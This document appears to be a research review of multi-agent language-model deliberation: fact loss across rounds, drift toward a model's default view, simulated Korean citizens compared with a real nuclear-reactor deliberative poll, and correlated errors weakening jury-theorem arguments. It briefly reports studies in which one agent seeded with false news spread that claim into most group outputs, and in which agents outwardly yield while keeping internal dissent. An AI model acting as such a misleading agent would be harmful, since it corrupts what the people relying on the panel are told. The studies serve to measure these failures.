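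Suppose a group starts evenly split, with a slight lean towards yes (h = 0.1) and T = 1. If J is 2, the share of agents saying yes rises from 50% to 55%, 65%, 80%, 93% and then 97% over five rounds. If J is 0.5, it levels off at about 60%. The tipping point in a very large group is J = T, but the change is more gradual in a small group.

In one of Okawa's tests, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents chose stocks together. With little randomness, they soon concentrated on American companies, and more randomness weakened this tendency. The equation fits that pattern, but it treats agents as if they saw only each other's positions, and so omits the facts and arguments that are supposed to make deliberation worthwhile.

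### Following facts through a discussion

DelibTrace, which Wan, Wu and colleagues introduced in *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), tracks individual facts from round to round. It covers 710 quarrels from Reddit on which human judges disagreed, and 1,044 news stories that each raise a contested yes-or-no question. GPT-5 broke each case into short facts, on average about 12 per quarrel and 16 per news story, and marked the ones that could influence the answer as critical. It then sorted the facts into four overlapping sets, so that no agent would start with all of them.

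Each agent received one set of facts and a stance, yes or no, and wrote an opening post that was supposed to mention every fact. In each of three further rounds, it read its own previous post and other agents' posts, then wrote a paragraph with its updated view. It was instructed to keep its known facts as far as possible, but the later prompts didn't include its original facts, so a fact was unlikely to return once every agent had left it out.

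In one case, a woman has repeatedly reminded her boyfriend to renew his passport before a foreign trip that cost them about $1,000 each. She plans to say no more, and to go alone if he misses the deadline. The question is whether she is wrong. One GPT-4.1 agent started with six facts. Its last post contained two of them, plus one that it had picked up from the others. Its retention score is the number of facts on both lists divided by the number on either:

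retention = |before ∩ after| / |before ∪ after| = 2/7 = 28.6%

If the agent had not picked up the extra fact, its score would have been higher, at 2/6 or 33.3%. The individual score therefore falls when an agent learns a fact from others, which is odd in a measure of deliberation. The group score avoids this by comparing the facts any agent started with to the facts in any agent's latest post. In the passport case, the group score fell to 40%.

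Wan and colleagues measured disagreement by stance entropy:

H = −(p log p + q log q)

Here p is the share of agents that say yes and q the share that say no. Four agents split two against two have an entropy of 1, using logarithms to base 2. If one agent changes sides, the entropy is −(0.75 log 0.75 + 0.25 log 0.25) = 0.81, and if all four agree it is 0.

### What the groups lost

The table shows the share of critical facts that groups still mentioned after three rounds. In the "all" columns, every agent read every other agent's posts. In the "chain" columns, each agent read only its neighbours' posts.

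| Model | Ethics, all | Ethics, chain | News, all | News, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.2% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.7% | 77.5% | 64.8% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 78.3% | 78.1% | 71.5% | 70.9% |

The groups therefore lost between 22% and 73% of the critical facts. GPT-4.1 lost the most, perhaps partly because it writes concisely. When Wan and colleagues asked each model to describe news articles briefly, GPT-4.1 averaged 87 words, Qwen 133 and Gemini 146. Disagreement also shrank. Among GPT-4.1 agents, stance entropy fell steadily over the rounds for both kinds of case.

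Rewriting a post three times could lose facts even without a discussion. Wan and colleagues tested this with a sealed monologue, in which GPT-4.1 agents revised their own posts without reading anyone else's. On the news stories, these agents lost 19% of the critical facts, compared with 68% in a full discussion, so most of the loss depended on reading other agents' posts. The agents may have been agreeing on a simpler story, or they may have had too little space to keep the facts, since each had to respond to the others within a single paragraph. Allowing longer posts would help distinguish these explanations.

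### Whether the lost facts mattered

Some of this compression is harmless. GPT-5 counted a fact only if the post fully supported it, so a post that mentioned the expired passport but left out "since May 2018" would lose a fact about the date. The agent in the passport case kept mentioning the repeated reminders to the end, which arguably matter most. But its last two posts never mention a passport, so someone who read only those would not know what the reminders were about.

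The opening posts contained nearly all of the facts, so a person who reads the whole transcript can still find them. The loss affects people who read only the final posts, and any vote or summary based on those posts.

It is also unclear how many of the facts GPT-5 labeled "critical" really were. When human annotators were asked which of two facts was critical for discussing the issue, they agreed with GPT-5's labels 77% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. They agreed more often on which facts a post mentioned (90%) and which side it took (98%). The evidence that facts disappeared is therefore stronger than the evidence that critical facts did.

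Wan and colleagues also used GPT-5 to judge whether the surviving facts would seriously mislead a reader. For the ethical cases, it rated them misleading 31% of the time after one round and 65% after three. They did not compare this with a short summary by a person, which would omit facts too. The number of surviving facts was only weakly related to whether GPT-5 rated them misleading (correlations of −0.26 and −0.31), so which facts survive probably matters more than how many.

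In another test, Wan and colleagues chose quarrels where people agreed on the answer and a single model gave that same answer. After a discussion, the group's majority was wrong in 19.2% of them. This doesn't show that missing facts caused the errors. The single model was right in every chosen case, so discussion could not improve on its answers. If half the agents were assigned the wrong answer at the start, as DelibTrace's design allows, that could also explain some of the errors.

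Puzzles with a correct answer give clearer evidence that groups decide badly when facts go unshared. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built 65 tasks in which the facts that every agent has point to the wrong option. In one, the agents must choose where to send people in an emergency. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. West City looks safe unless the agents combine these facts.

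Across 15 models from 2025 or earlier, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. Human groups also did worse on three of the tasks, scoring 38.5% after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which human groups spent far more time discussing facts they all had than facts only one member had. In the puzzles, agents often never mention their private facts, whereas in DelibTrace they state them in the opening posts and later drop them.

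### Drift to the model's own answer

DelibTrace also compared each group's final majority with the answer its underlying model gave when asked directly. The two matched in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, the type of case and who read whose posts. Wan and colleagues conclude that discussion often moves groups towards positions the model already favours.

That range is hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues don't report how often the model and the group each said yes. If each said yes 80% of the time, independently of the other, they would still match in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. The calculation also counts an evenly divided group as a yes, which adds further distortion.

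A bigger problem is that the direct question came with a full description of the case. A group that pooled all its facts and reasoned well could be expected to give the same answer as a model that had all the facts from the start, so a high match rate could be a sign of successful deliberation. Taubenfeld and colleagues' retraining experiment is much better evidence of drift, because changing the model's opinion made the agents' opinions shift with it.

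### Whether there was disagreement to lose

The falling entropy in DelibTrace is similarly ambiguous. The agents' opening stances came from their instructions, so an agent that changed sides may have been returning to the stance the model would have taken without those instructions. A sealed monologue could test this, but Wan and colleagues report results only on facts, not stances, for that condition.

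Models often change their answers without influence from other agents. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took exam questions on which five GPT-4o agents had disagreed and asked each agent to reconsider without seeing the others' answers. The agents changed 37% of their answers, compared with 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus. These were factual questions, but experiments on moral debate need the same control before anyone attributes a change of stance to the other agents.

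When newer models choose their own positions, they rarely change them. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three agents discuss 50 survey questions about politics and society. The agents ran on GPT-5.6, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, and had no assigned stance. They kept their first answer through the end of the debate in 92% to 97% of comparisons. Even when Qian secretly told one agent to oppose another, the opposed agent changed its answer only 7.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% in an ordinary debate.

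This suggests that much of the disagreement that disappeared in DelibTrace was there only because the designers had assigned it. It doesn't refute DelibTrace, though, because Qian's agents all had the same information and had chosen their own answers.

*The Deliberative Deficit* tested groups of five agents running on leading models from late 2025. The groups started with about a third of the diversity of views found in real citizens' assemblies. After discussion, the agents' views were slightly further apart, while the human participants' views had moved closer together. In a small follow-up, agents with personas based on real participants' values started with more diversity than the humans had. Discussion brought these agents closer on which considerations mattered but not on which policies they preferred.

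An agent that gives in may have changed only what it writes. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) examined the internal activity of four models whose agents had yielded to a unanimous majority. In all four, they found traces of the premise behind the agent's original answer, even when the prompt no longer showed that answer. A unanimous vote can therefore overstate how far the agents agree.

### Keeping the disagreement

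The easiest way to preserve disagreement is to tell agents to be stubborn. When Wan and colleagues instructed agents to change their minds only if the evidence was overwhelming, stance entropy stayed much higher than without the instruction, but facts disappeared at about the same rate. The agents kept their assigned conclusions but lost the evidence for them, so a reader would learn little from their continued disagreement.

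Reminding agents of their beliefs may not help much either. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) gave agents the initial beliefs of people from real group discussions. Only 34.6% of agents on an ordinary chat model and 17.1% on a reasoning model kept their belief throughout. Telling agents to stay in role made the groups somewhat more like the human ones, but repeating each agent's belief at every turn did not improve the match further.

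### Keeping the facts

On the news stories, a group that combined GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the critical facts, only slightly more than the 56.2% average for the three models used separately. A group of three GPT models of different ages kept 35.7%, and Wan and colleagues conclude that mixing model families slows the loss of facts. But most of the mixed group's advantage over the GPT group probably came from including two models that keep more facts, since groups running only on Gemini or only on Qwen kept even more than the mixed group (64.8% and 71.5% when all the agents read each other's posts). This comparison gives little support to the theoretical reasons for expecting mixing models to help.

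Changing the protocol had a much larger effect in Li and colleagues' puzzles. They tried several versions on 18 of the tasks.

| Protocol | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| A separate agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents exchange facts and doubts, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| The program reveals every agent's facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

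In the third protocol, each agent spends two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, it summarises the strongest evidence and what remains uncertain. The protocol is simple to copy in a moral panel, and it doesn't require anyone to know in advance which facts are missing.

Revealing the facts once may not be enough to keep them in a longer discussion, since DelibTrace's agents did that in their opening posts. Designers could also keep a shared list of facts and paste it into every prompt, similar to the "evidence ledgers" that Wan and colleagues propose but haven't tested. Readers could then compare the final posts with the list to see which facts the agents had stopped mentioning.

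Such a list would preserve false claims too, so each entry would need a source. In one DelibTrace test, a single agent started with a false version of a news story while the others had true facts. After the discussion, 58.9% of the groups' final outputs contained the false claim, although GPT-4.1 recognised every such claim when it had the full article. The agents kept 19.3% of the critical facts, compared with 32.2% in news discussions without the misleading agent. Wan and colleagues instead compare the 19.3% with 46.5%, which is the figure for the ethical cases, so the misleading agent's effect on the true facts was about half as large as they suggest.

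## Simulated citizens against real surveys and a real deliberative poll

In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a representative sample of citizens about a policy, give them balanced information, and bring them together to discuss the policy and question experts with competing views. They then survey the same people again to learn what the public might think if it had time to study the issue.

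Such polls are slow and expensive, so an accurate simulation would be useful. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Chaemin Jang and colleagues tested whether language models could provide one. Between August and October 2026 they ran agents on GPT-6-sol (the main model), GPT-6-luna, GPT-4.1-mini, DeepSeek-V4.1, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen 3.8 Flash. They checked whether agents start with the opinions of the people they represent and whether discussion is what changes those opinions. Then they compared the agents with a real deliberative poll about two South Korean nuclear reactors.

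### 640 invented Koreans

The first set of agents played invented Korean citizens whose characteristics follow census data. Jang and colleagues chose 640 personas, four for every combination of sex, age group, education and region, and each included a short life story. The agents answered eight questions about environmental and family policy, choosing between two positions on each. The real answers came from two national surveys of about 3,000 people each.

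The answers of GPT-6-sol's agents differed from the survey results by 31 percentage points on average, and those of the other models' agents by 23 to 31. The agents' answers were much too one-sided. Nearly all of GPT-6-sol's agents preferred flexible work for parents to higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61% of people. Only 11% of its agents preferred tax benefits for families to cash support, compared with 56% of people. Because the public was fairly evenly divided on most questions, a program that always reported a 50–50 split would have been off by only 9 points.

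GPT-6-sol's agents did not reliably show which groups favour a policy more than others, which could have made the simulation useful even with the wrong averages. In 110 comparisons between groups, the agents matched the direction of the real difference in 49, reversed it in 51 and tied in the rest. The 39 comparisons where people differed by more than five points are more informative, because smaller differences in a survey may be due to chance. The agents matched the direction in 14 of those and reversed it in 19.

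Real people in the same demographic group also differed from one another far more than the agents did. The original surveys offered five to nine options and asked for a first and second choice. When Jang and colleagues used that format for three environmental questions, two GPT-6-sol agents of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people with the same characteristics. The original format also didn't bring the agents' averages any closer to the public's.

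Personas did affect the answers. Without one, GPT-6-sol missed by 41 points. The instruction "You are a South Korean citizen" reduced the error only to 39, and adding sex, age, education and region reduced it to 30. Adding the life stories did not reduce it further. Those stories were invented, so this result is not evidence against digital twins built from real people's data.

The problem also occurs outside Korea. GPT-6-sol's agents missed by 33 points when they played Americans and answered in English. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Bisbee and colleagues in which simulated survey answers could match broad averages, but the answers varied too little and the results changed with the wording of the prompt.

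### Changing sides without an opponent

For the debates, Jang and colleagues put six agents in a room, three from each side of a question. Each agent spoke once per round for three rounds, in random order, and answered the original question privately after each round. Depending on the model, 41% to 50% of the agents changed sides. With GPT-6-sol, the even split turned into a clear majority on six of the seven questions tested. (On the eighth, too few agents held the minority view to fill a room.)

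In the transcripts, the agents appear to persuade one another. They responded to one another's points more in each round, and by the end had given nearly twice as many distinct reasons as in their first turn. To test whether the other agents caused the changes, the researchers reran the discussions with each agent reading only its own turns.

The table shows the percentage of GPT-6-sol agents that favoured the first position in each pair. The first column covers all 640 agents. Every room started at 50%.

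| Question | All agents, before any debate | Rooms after debate | Rooms after monologue | Korean public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment or economic growth | 90% | 95% | 95% | 68% |
| Stronger penalties or voluntary efforts | 43% | 42% | 33% | 54% |
| Adapting to climate change or expanding renewables | 97% | 99% | 100% | 70% |
| Renewable energy or recycling technology | 12% | 25% | 24% | 51% |
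| More childcare or a better curriculum | 79% | 93% | 97% | 58% |
| Tax benefits or cash support | 11% | 1% | 1% | 56% |
| Easier housing loans or priority for young families | 98% | 95% | 93% | 53% |

Support for the environment rose from 50% to 95% in the debates, but it rose just as far when agents had nobody to argue with, so the rise is not evidence that the agents in favour of economic growth lost the argument. The effect of the other agents is the difference between the debate and monologue columns, which is small on every question except penalties. In five of the six models, the average difference was less than half an agent per room.

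In both conditions, the rooms moved towards the answer that most of the model's agents had given before any debate. Taubenfeld and colleagues' partisan agents similarly drifted towards their model's default opinion. Sometimes a room abandoned a unanimous view. When all six GPT-6-luna agents started out preferring a better curriculum to more childcare, all six ended up preferring more childcare.

The other agents did have some influence. In individual GPT-6-sol rooms, the final counts in the debate and the monologue differed by about 0.3 agents more than two runs of the same monologue did. On the question about penalties, this extra difference was 1.2 agents. That was the only question on which GPT-6-sol's agents were closely divided at the start, so debate may matter more when the underlying model has no strong preference. This could be the case for many moral dilemmas, but one question about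 environmental policy is not enough evidence to tell.

The monologues also don't show that the agents changed sides for bad reasons. An agent that writes out its reasons three times might be reconsidering the question, as a person might. Asking GPT-6-sol's agents the question again without the monologues changed 16% of their answers but left the rooms close to an even split, so the writing seems to matter.

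It isn't possible to tell from the transcripts which changes depended on other agents. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how well the agents justified their views, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the monologues an average of 2.15 and the debates 1.95. They also rated rooms where nobody changed sides at least as highly as rooms where many did, on every measure except concern for the common good. These ratings are rough, because two human annotators who scored a sample for justification hardly agreed.

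### One sentence that stops the changes

The prompts in those debates did not restate which side each agent had chosen. When Jang and colleagues added one sentence stating the agent's side to its first speaking prompt, the share of GPT-6-sol agents that changed sides fell from about half to 1% or less. In the other models, it fell to between 1% and 27%. Having each agent argue for its side in an opening statement reduced side changes by about as much.

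The agents' own earlier words seem to have kept them from changing sides. In a separate run with GPT-6-sol, no agent left the side it had defended in its opening statement. When the researchers hid an agent's own turns from the transcript it read before the private question, 47% of agents changed sides. Hiding an ally's turns had no effect.

A designer can therefore make half the agents change their minds by removing one sentence, or almost none by adding it. Personas in moral panels usually tell the agent which view to defend, so a Kantian agent that never changes its view may only be repeating its instructions. The experiment can't rule out that the agents read the added sentence as an order not to change sides.

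### The panel on Shin-Kori 5 and 6

In 2017, South Korea's new president, Moon Jae-in, stopped work on two partly built reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and promised to follow the recommendation of a citizens' panel. According to Participedia, an online collection of case studies on public participation, the panel spent 33 days preparing and discussing. Its members received a 70-page book and 11 video lectures, then met for three days in October. In each of four sessions, they heard presentations from both sides, talked for an hour in groups of nine or ten, and put questions to the experts. *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead* (Jung, 2017) reported that 59.5% of the 471 members voted to resume construction and 40.5% to stop it for good.

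Jang and colleagues compare agents with the panel members who had taken a side at each stage. Of these members, 57.0% supported resuming in the first survey, 59.3% after studying the materials and 59.2% after the three-day meeting. These percentages barely change, but they leave out the undecided, who fell from 35.8% of the panel to 3.3%. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for stopping rose from about 28% to 39%.

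*Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019) reports that about 130 members were undecided before the meeting and about 13 afterwards. The head of the commission that ran the poll said many members in their twenties and thirties had changed their views. A good simulation would have to reproduce these changes as well as the steady 59%.

### The same question for 498 agents

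Jang and colleagues based their agents on 498 people from the poll's first survey, which had reached about 20,000 people by phone, rather than on the panel members. They matched these 498 to the panel on initial opinion, sex and age. Each agent's profile gave a respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and political party, but not the respondent's opinion on the reactors. The agents answered the question, read a short summary of each side's case, and answered again. They then debated in groups of six for three rounds.

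The table shows the percentage in favor of resuming construction. For the last column, each agent was also given its respondent's answer to the first survey, unless that person was undecided.

| | At first | After reading | After debate | After monologue | After debate, with the respondent's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% | 51.4% |
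| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% | 43.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% | 51.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% | 52.8% |

Only Claude Haiku's agents started close enough to the panel for chance to explain the gap. Reading the summaries made agents less favourable to resuming construction in five of the six models, while the real panel became slightly more favourable after its much longer preparation. After the debate, a majority of each model's agents favoured stopping construction, although GPT-4.1-mini's majority was very narrow. The monologues ended within 9 points of the debates, and in four models they ended closer to the real panel than the debates did.

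The main comparison is imperfect because the agents had to choose a side even if their respondents were undecided. Jang and colleagues therefore asked again with a third option, to reserve judgment. Before the debate, between 11% and 67% of agents chose it, depending on the model. Even with this option, the agents didn't match the panel after the debate. Between 13% and 29% of their answers would have had to change to match the panel's three-way split, compared with about 3% for two random samples with the same opinions.

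The agents did much better at predicting which groups were more supportive. Where two groups of real respondents differed by more than five points, the agents put them in the right order in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. This may be because these profiles included a political party, which the 640 invented citizens lacked, and the governing party and the opposition disagreed about the reactors. Even so, the agents' support within each group was off by 10 to 32 points on average. A planner could use such agents to guess which groups would support a policy more, but not whether most people would support it.

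Giving agents their respondents' first answers brought every model's final result closer to the panel's, but mostly because agents took the side they were given. About 64% of the agents received an answer, and 57% of those answers favored resuming. If all these agents kept the answer they were given, and 44% of the rest favored resuming, as GPT-6-sol's agents did in the ordinary debate, the result would be 0.64 × 57 + 0.36 × 44 = 52%, close to GPT-6-sol's actual 51.4%.

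### Whose argument it is

Jang and colleagues also tested whether the source of an argument changes how agents respond to it. Every agent read a statement opposing its view, and only the label on the statement varied.

| Label on the statement | GPT-6-sol agents that switched | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own last turn | 93% | 81–93% |
| No label | 75% | 36–91% |
| An expert | 34% | 15–76% |
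| Another participant | 18% | 10–57% |

The researchers conclude that agents discount what their peers say. This fits the small difference between debates and monologues, but the expert label also reduced switching in every model, so agents may be discounting anything that comes from someone else. An agent that reads a statement as its own last turn may also switch just to stay consistent. The experiment had no human comparison, so real people might discount other participants too. Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that GPT-4.1 was very likely to repeat the verdict of whichever agent had just spoken, so the result may not carry over to other tasks.

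### A plant called Garam

When Jang and colleagues asked the six models for the outcome of the real poll without giving them a persona, all six correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction. To check whether recall of the outcome had distorted the simulation, the researchers renamed the reactors "Garam units 1 and 2" and removed the date and most of the place names.

The new name didn't help, as no model's final result came more than 2 points closer to the panel's and three moved further away. GPT-6-luna's post-debate support for resuming fell from 45.0% to 18.7%. The models may still have recognised the case, because the summaries kept the construction figures and mentioned a real earthquake nearby. If they did, they failed to match the panel's result even though they had it available.

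### How far the comparison reaches

A profile with five facts contains very little information about a person. Agents built from long interviews might start closer to the panel, although that wouldn't make them respond to one another. The models also ran with their reasoning modes switched off, and they might behave differently with them on.

The simulated discussion was much more limited than the real one. Each agent wrote two to four sentences per round, with no moderator and no experts to question. Real participants also respond to how an event is run. *The Effects and Antecedents of Perceived Fairness in the Deliberative Process* (2021) reports that members of the Shin-Kori panel who considered the process fair were more likely to change their opinions. Panel members tended to consider it fair if they trusted the information and felt that different views were accepted in the discussions.

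It isn't clear how much the real panel's discussions contributed either. According to Participedia, many members complained that an hour was too short for nine or ten people, especially as each group spent much of it preparing questions for the experts. Jang and colleagues had no human equivalent of the sealed monologue, such as a second panel that received the same materials but never met. Their comparison therefore shows that the agents failed to reproduce the effects of the whole event, but not whether they failed to reproduce the effect of the discussions alone.

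The debates and the poll are all Korean, and the poll is a single case. But the burden of proof is on anyone who proposes replacing public consultation with a simulation, and the early evidence is poor because six models all picked the losing side.

### Simulating a public or finding arguments

Jang and colleagues advise against using agents to simulate a public, and think using them to surface arguments for people to consider is more promising. They did not test this second use, because their surveys recorded opinions but not the reasons behind them. They report that GPT-6-sol's agents had given about four distinct reasons each by the end of a debate, and that about three quarters had given reasons for both sides. But this doesn't show that real citizens hold these reasons, or that the reasons would be new to a policymaker.

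Other research offers little help with that question because few of the simulation studies that Ma and colleagues reviewed collected free text. Ma and colleagues suggest that free text could also help researchers find out how a model interprets a question before they rely on its answers.

A simulation can also test a poll's procedures without predicting anyone's opinion. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) describes a simulator that tracks which arguments each participant would see under different rules for selecting arguments. The simulated participants never change their minds, because the simulator's designers think modeling persuasion would require assumptions "we have no basis for". Jang and colleagues' results support that caution.

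The Shin-Kori poll could be used to test whether agents raise useful arguments. In each of the four sessions, every small group chose one question for the experts on each side, for roughly 400 questions in all. If records of the questions survive, researchers could check how many of the panel's concerns the agents also raised. They would have to exclude any points that appeared in the summaries the agents had read.

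They could also search the agents' debates for the position the panel eventually reached. Although most members voted to finish the two reactors, 53.2% wanted South Korea to reduce its use of nuclear power, and only 9.7% wanted to expand it. *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea* (Isozaki, 2018) suggests that members chose to resume construction because the country could not switch to renewable energy immediately. The government then resumed construction and ruled out any new reactors. Jang and colleagues' agents could vote only to resume or stop construction, but they could have proposed this combination in their debates.

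## Whether arguments for group deliberation hold when one model plays every part

A panel of agents doesn't have to resemble the public to reach good answers. Well-known reasons to expect groups to judge better than individuals include Condorcet's jury theorem, Hong and Page's result on diverse problem-solvers, and the claim that people reason better when others challenge them. These arguments were meant for groups of separate people, and some of their premises fail when one model writes every part.

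### Condorcet's jury theorem

*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the premises of Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. Voters decide by majority between two options, one of them correct. All voters have the same chance of being right, which is above 50%. They also vote independently, so no vote depends on another or on a shared influence. Under these premises, a larger group (with an odd number of voters) is more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as it grows.

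| 25 voters | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Each right 60% of the time, independently | 85% |
| Each right 60% of the time, but all right or all wrong together in 70% of cases | 67% |
| Each right 60% of the time, always together | 60% |
| Each right 40% of the time, independently | 15% |

In the second row, the group is no better than one voter in 70% of cases and gets the full benefit of voting in the rest, so its accuracy is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 84.6% = 67.4%. The last row shows that adding voters makes a group less accurate if each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

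Copies of one model easily meet the premise of equal ability. Many moral panels violate the two-option premise, as Zohny's did with its four policies. Independence is a bigger problem, and agents can violate it without reading one another's answers. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly may be almost always right on some questions and almost always wrong on others. If so, asking it the same question 25 times will mostly produce the same answer.

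Condorcet's theorem also supports voting rather than discussion. Agents' votes are no longer independent once they have read one another's answers, so a designer who relies on the theorem should collect the votes before the debate starts.

### How often models are wrong together

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, gave 28 models four tasks with known answers, including fact-checking and code review. They estimated how strongly the models' errors were correlated, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together). For repeated answers from the same model, the median was 1.00, and taking the majority of three answers was hardly better than taking one. For open models from different families, the average was about 0.6.

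Their formula gives the accuracy that a majority approaches as the group grows without limit:

limit = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here p is each voter's chance of being right, ρ is the correlation, and Φ turns a position on the bell curve into a probability. If p and ρ are both 0.6, the limit is 63%, so an unlimited number of such models voting together would be only three percentage points more accurate than one model.

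In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families, all from 2025 or earlier, judge how pairs of sentences relate. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

The panel of nine models was right 72% of the time, while independent voters with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation between their errors. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

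Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. This comparison favours people, because the "correct" label was the one that most of 100 human annotators chose. Some of the models' shared errors may therefore be disagreements with the human majority. The same problem would arise if researchers scored a moral panel against public opinion.

Better models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models are more likely to agree when both are wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

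Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is more encouraging for a panel that collects considerations than for one that votes, because only one agent has to raise a good point, though the reader must still be able to recognise it.

### Debate or vote

Most tests of debate compare a single agent with a group that talks, so they can't separate the effect of talking from the effect of having several answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the two effects in *Debate or Vote*. Five agents running on the same small 2024 model either voted immediately or debated for several rounds and then voted.

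| Average over seven tests | One agent | Vote without debate | Best form of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

For Qwen, voting outperforms debate only because of the arithmetic test. Without that test, voting averages 73.2% and the same form of debate averages 73.4%. For Llama, voting stays ahead even when arithmetic is excluded. Three GPT-4 agents did about equally well with voting and with debate.

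Du and colleagues found that debate clearly beat voting, but Choi and colleagues trace part of such gains to the program that reads the agents' answers. When they used Du and colleagues' method on school mathematics, debate scored 75% and voting 67%. When they told the agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 89% and voting 94%.

They also offer a mathematical explanation. Each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total. After each round, the agent adds the answers it has just seen, including its own. Suppose five identical agents start with tallies of 6 for the correct answer and 4 for a wrong one, so that each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of the five answers will be correct, and the tallies become 9 to 6, which is still 60%. If four answers are correct, the chance rises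 to 67%, and if only two are, it falls to 53%. The chance of being right is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value is its current value.

In this model, debate doesn't make the average agent more accurate, but it exposes all the agents to the same random influences. A vote after the debate therefore pools less independent information than a vote before it.

The proof assumes that an agent's neighbours are, on average, as likely to be right as the agent itself. Identical agents who all see one another's answers meet this condition. Choi and colleagues also assume that agents answer at the same time, and note that their analysis may not carry over to agents that speak in turn or start with different beliefs. The most important assumption is that agents count answers and ignore the reasons given for them. People who think debate is useful believe that good reasons are more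 persuasive than bad ones. The theorem shows only that debate gains nothing on average if this belief is false.

The evidence on whether debate moves agents toward correct answers is mixed. In most of Choi and colleagues' tests, the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly level, though Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49% to 40% over five rounds. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested 23 small open models and found that agents corrected errors more often than they abandoned right answers. In ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange and then stayed flat. Correct answers therefore do seem somewhat more persuasive than wrong ones. But in the same study, three agents debating for three rounds averaged 84.4%, compared with 84.8% for a vote among nine separate answers, and the debate used more than three times as much text.

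Only one of Choi and colleagues' tests involved values. The agents picked which of two chatbot replies people had judged more helpful or less harmful. With the small models, debate and voting both scored about 50%, the same as chance, so the test doesn't show which method is better for moral questions. Choi and colleagues also improved debate by making agents keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority. On a moral panel, that rule would prevent a lone objector from persuading the majority.

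### Diverse problem-solvers

Lu Hong and Scott Page made a different case for groups in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They found that a team picked at random from a large, varied pool can beat a team of the pool's best performers, because the best performers tend to be alike and get stuck in the same places.

Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, lists the theorem's premises. All members rank the possible solutions the same way, and one solution is best. No member ever makes a solution worse, but none can reach the best one from every starting point. Someone in the pool can improve on any solution that isn't the best. Members take turns improving the current solution until nobody can improve it further. One member performs best on average, and the pool contains unlimited copies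 of every member.

Two of the solvers in Romaniega's example can stand for agents that suggest plans for Ines's father. The plans run from worst to best.

| Current plan | Agent 1 suggests | Agent 2 suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | Lock the door at night | No improvement |
| Lock the door at night | No improvement | Hire a night carer |
| Hire a night carer | Hire a carer he already knows | No improvement |

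Agent 1 is better on average if every starting point is equally likely. But a team of Agent 1 copies stops at the locked door if it starts with "change nothing", while the two agents together always reach the best plan.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore uses the result to defend democracy. She argues that large, inclusive groups contain more ways of thinking, and that nobody knows in advance which ways of thinking a political problem will require. She concludes that many ordinary citizens can decide better than a few very able people.

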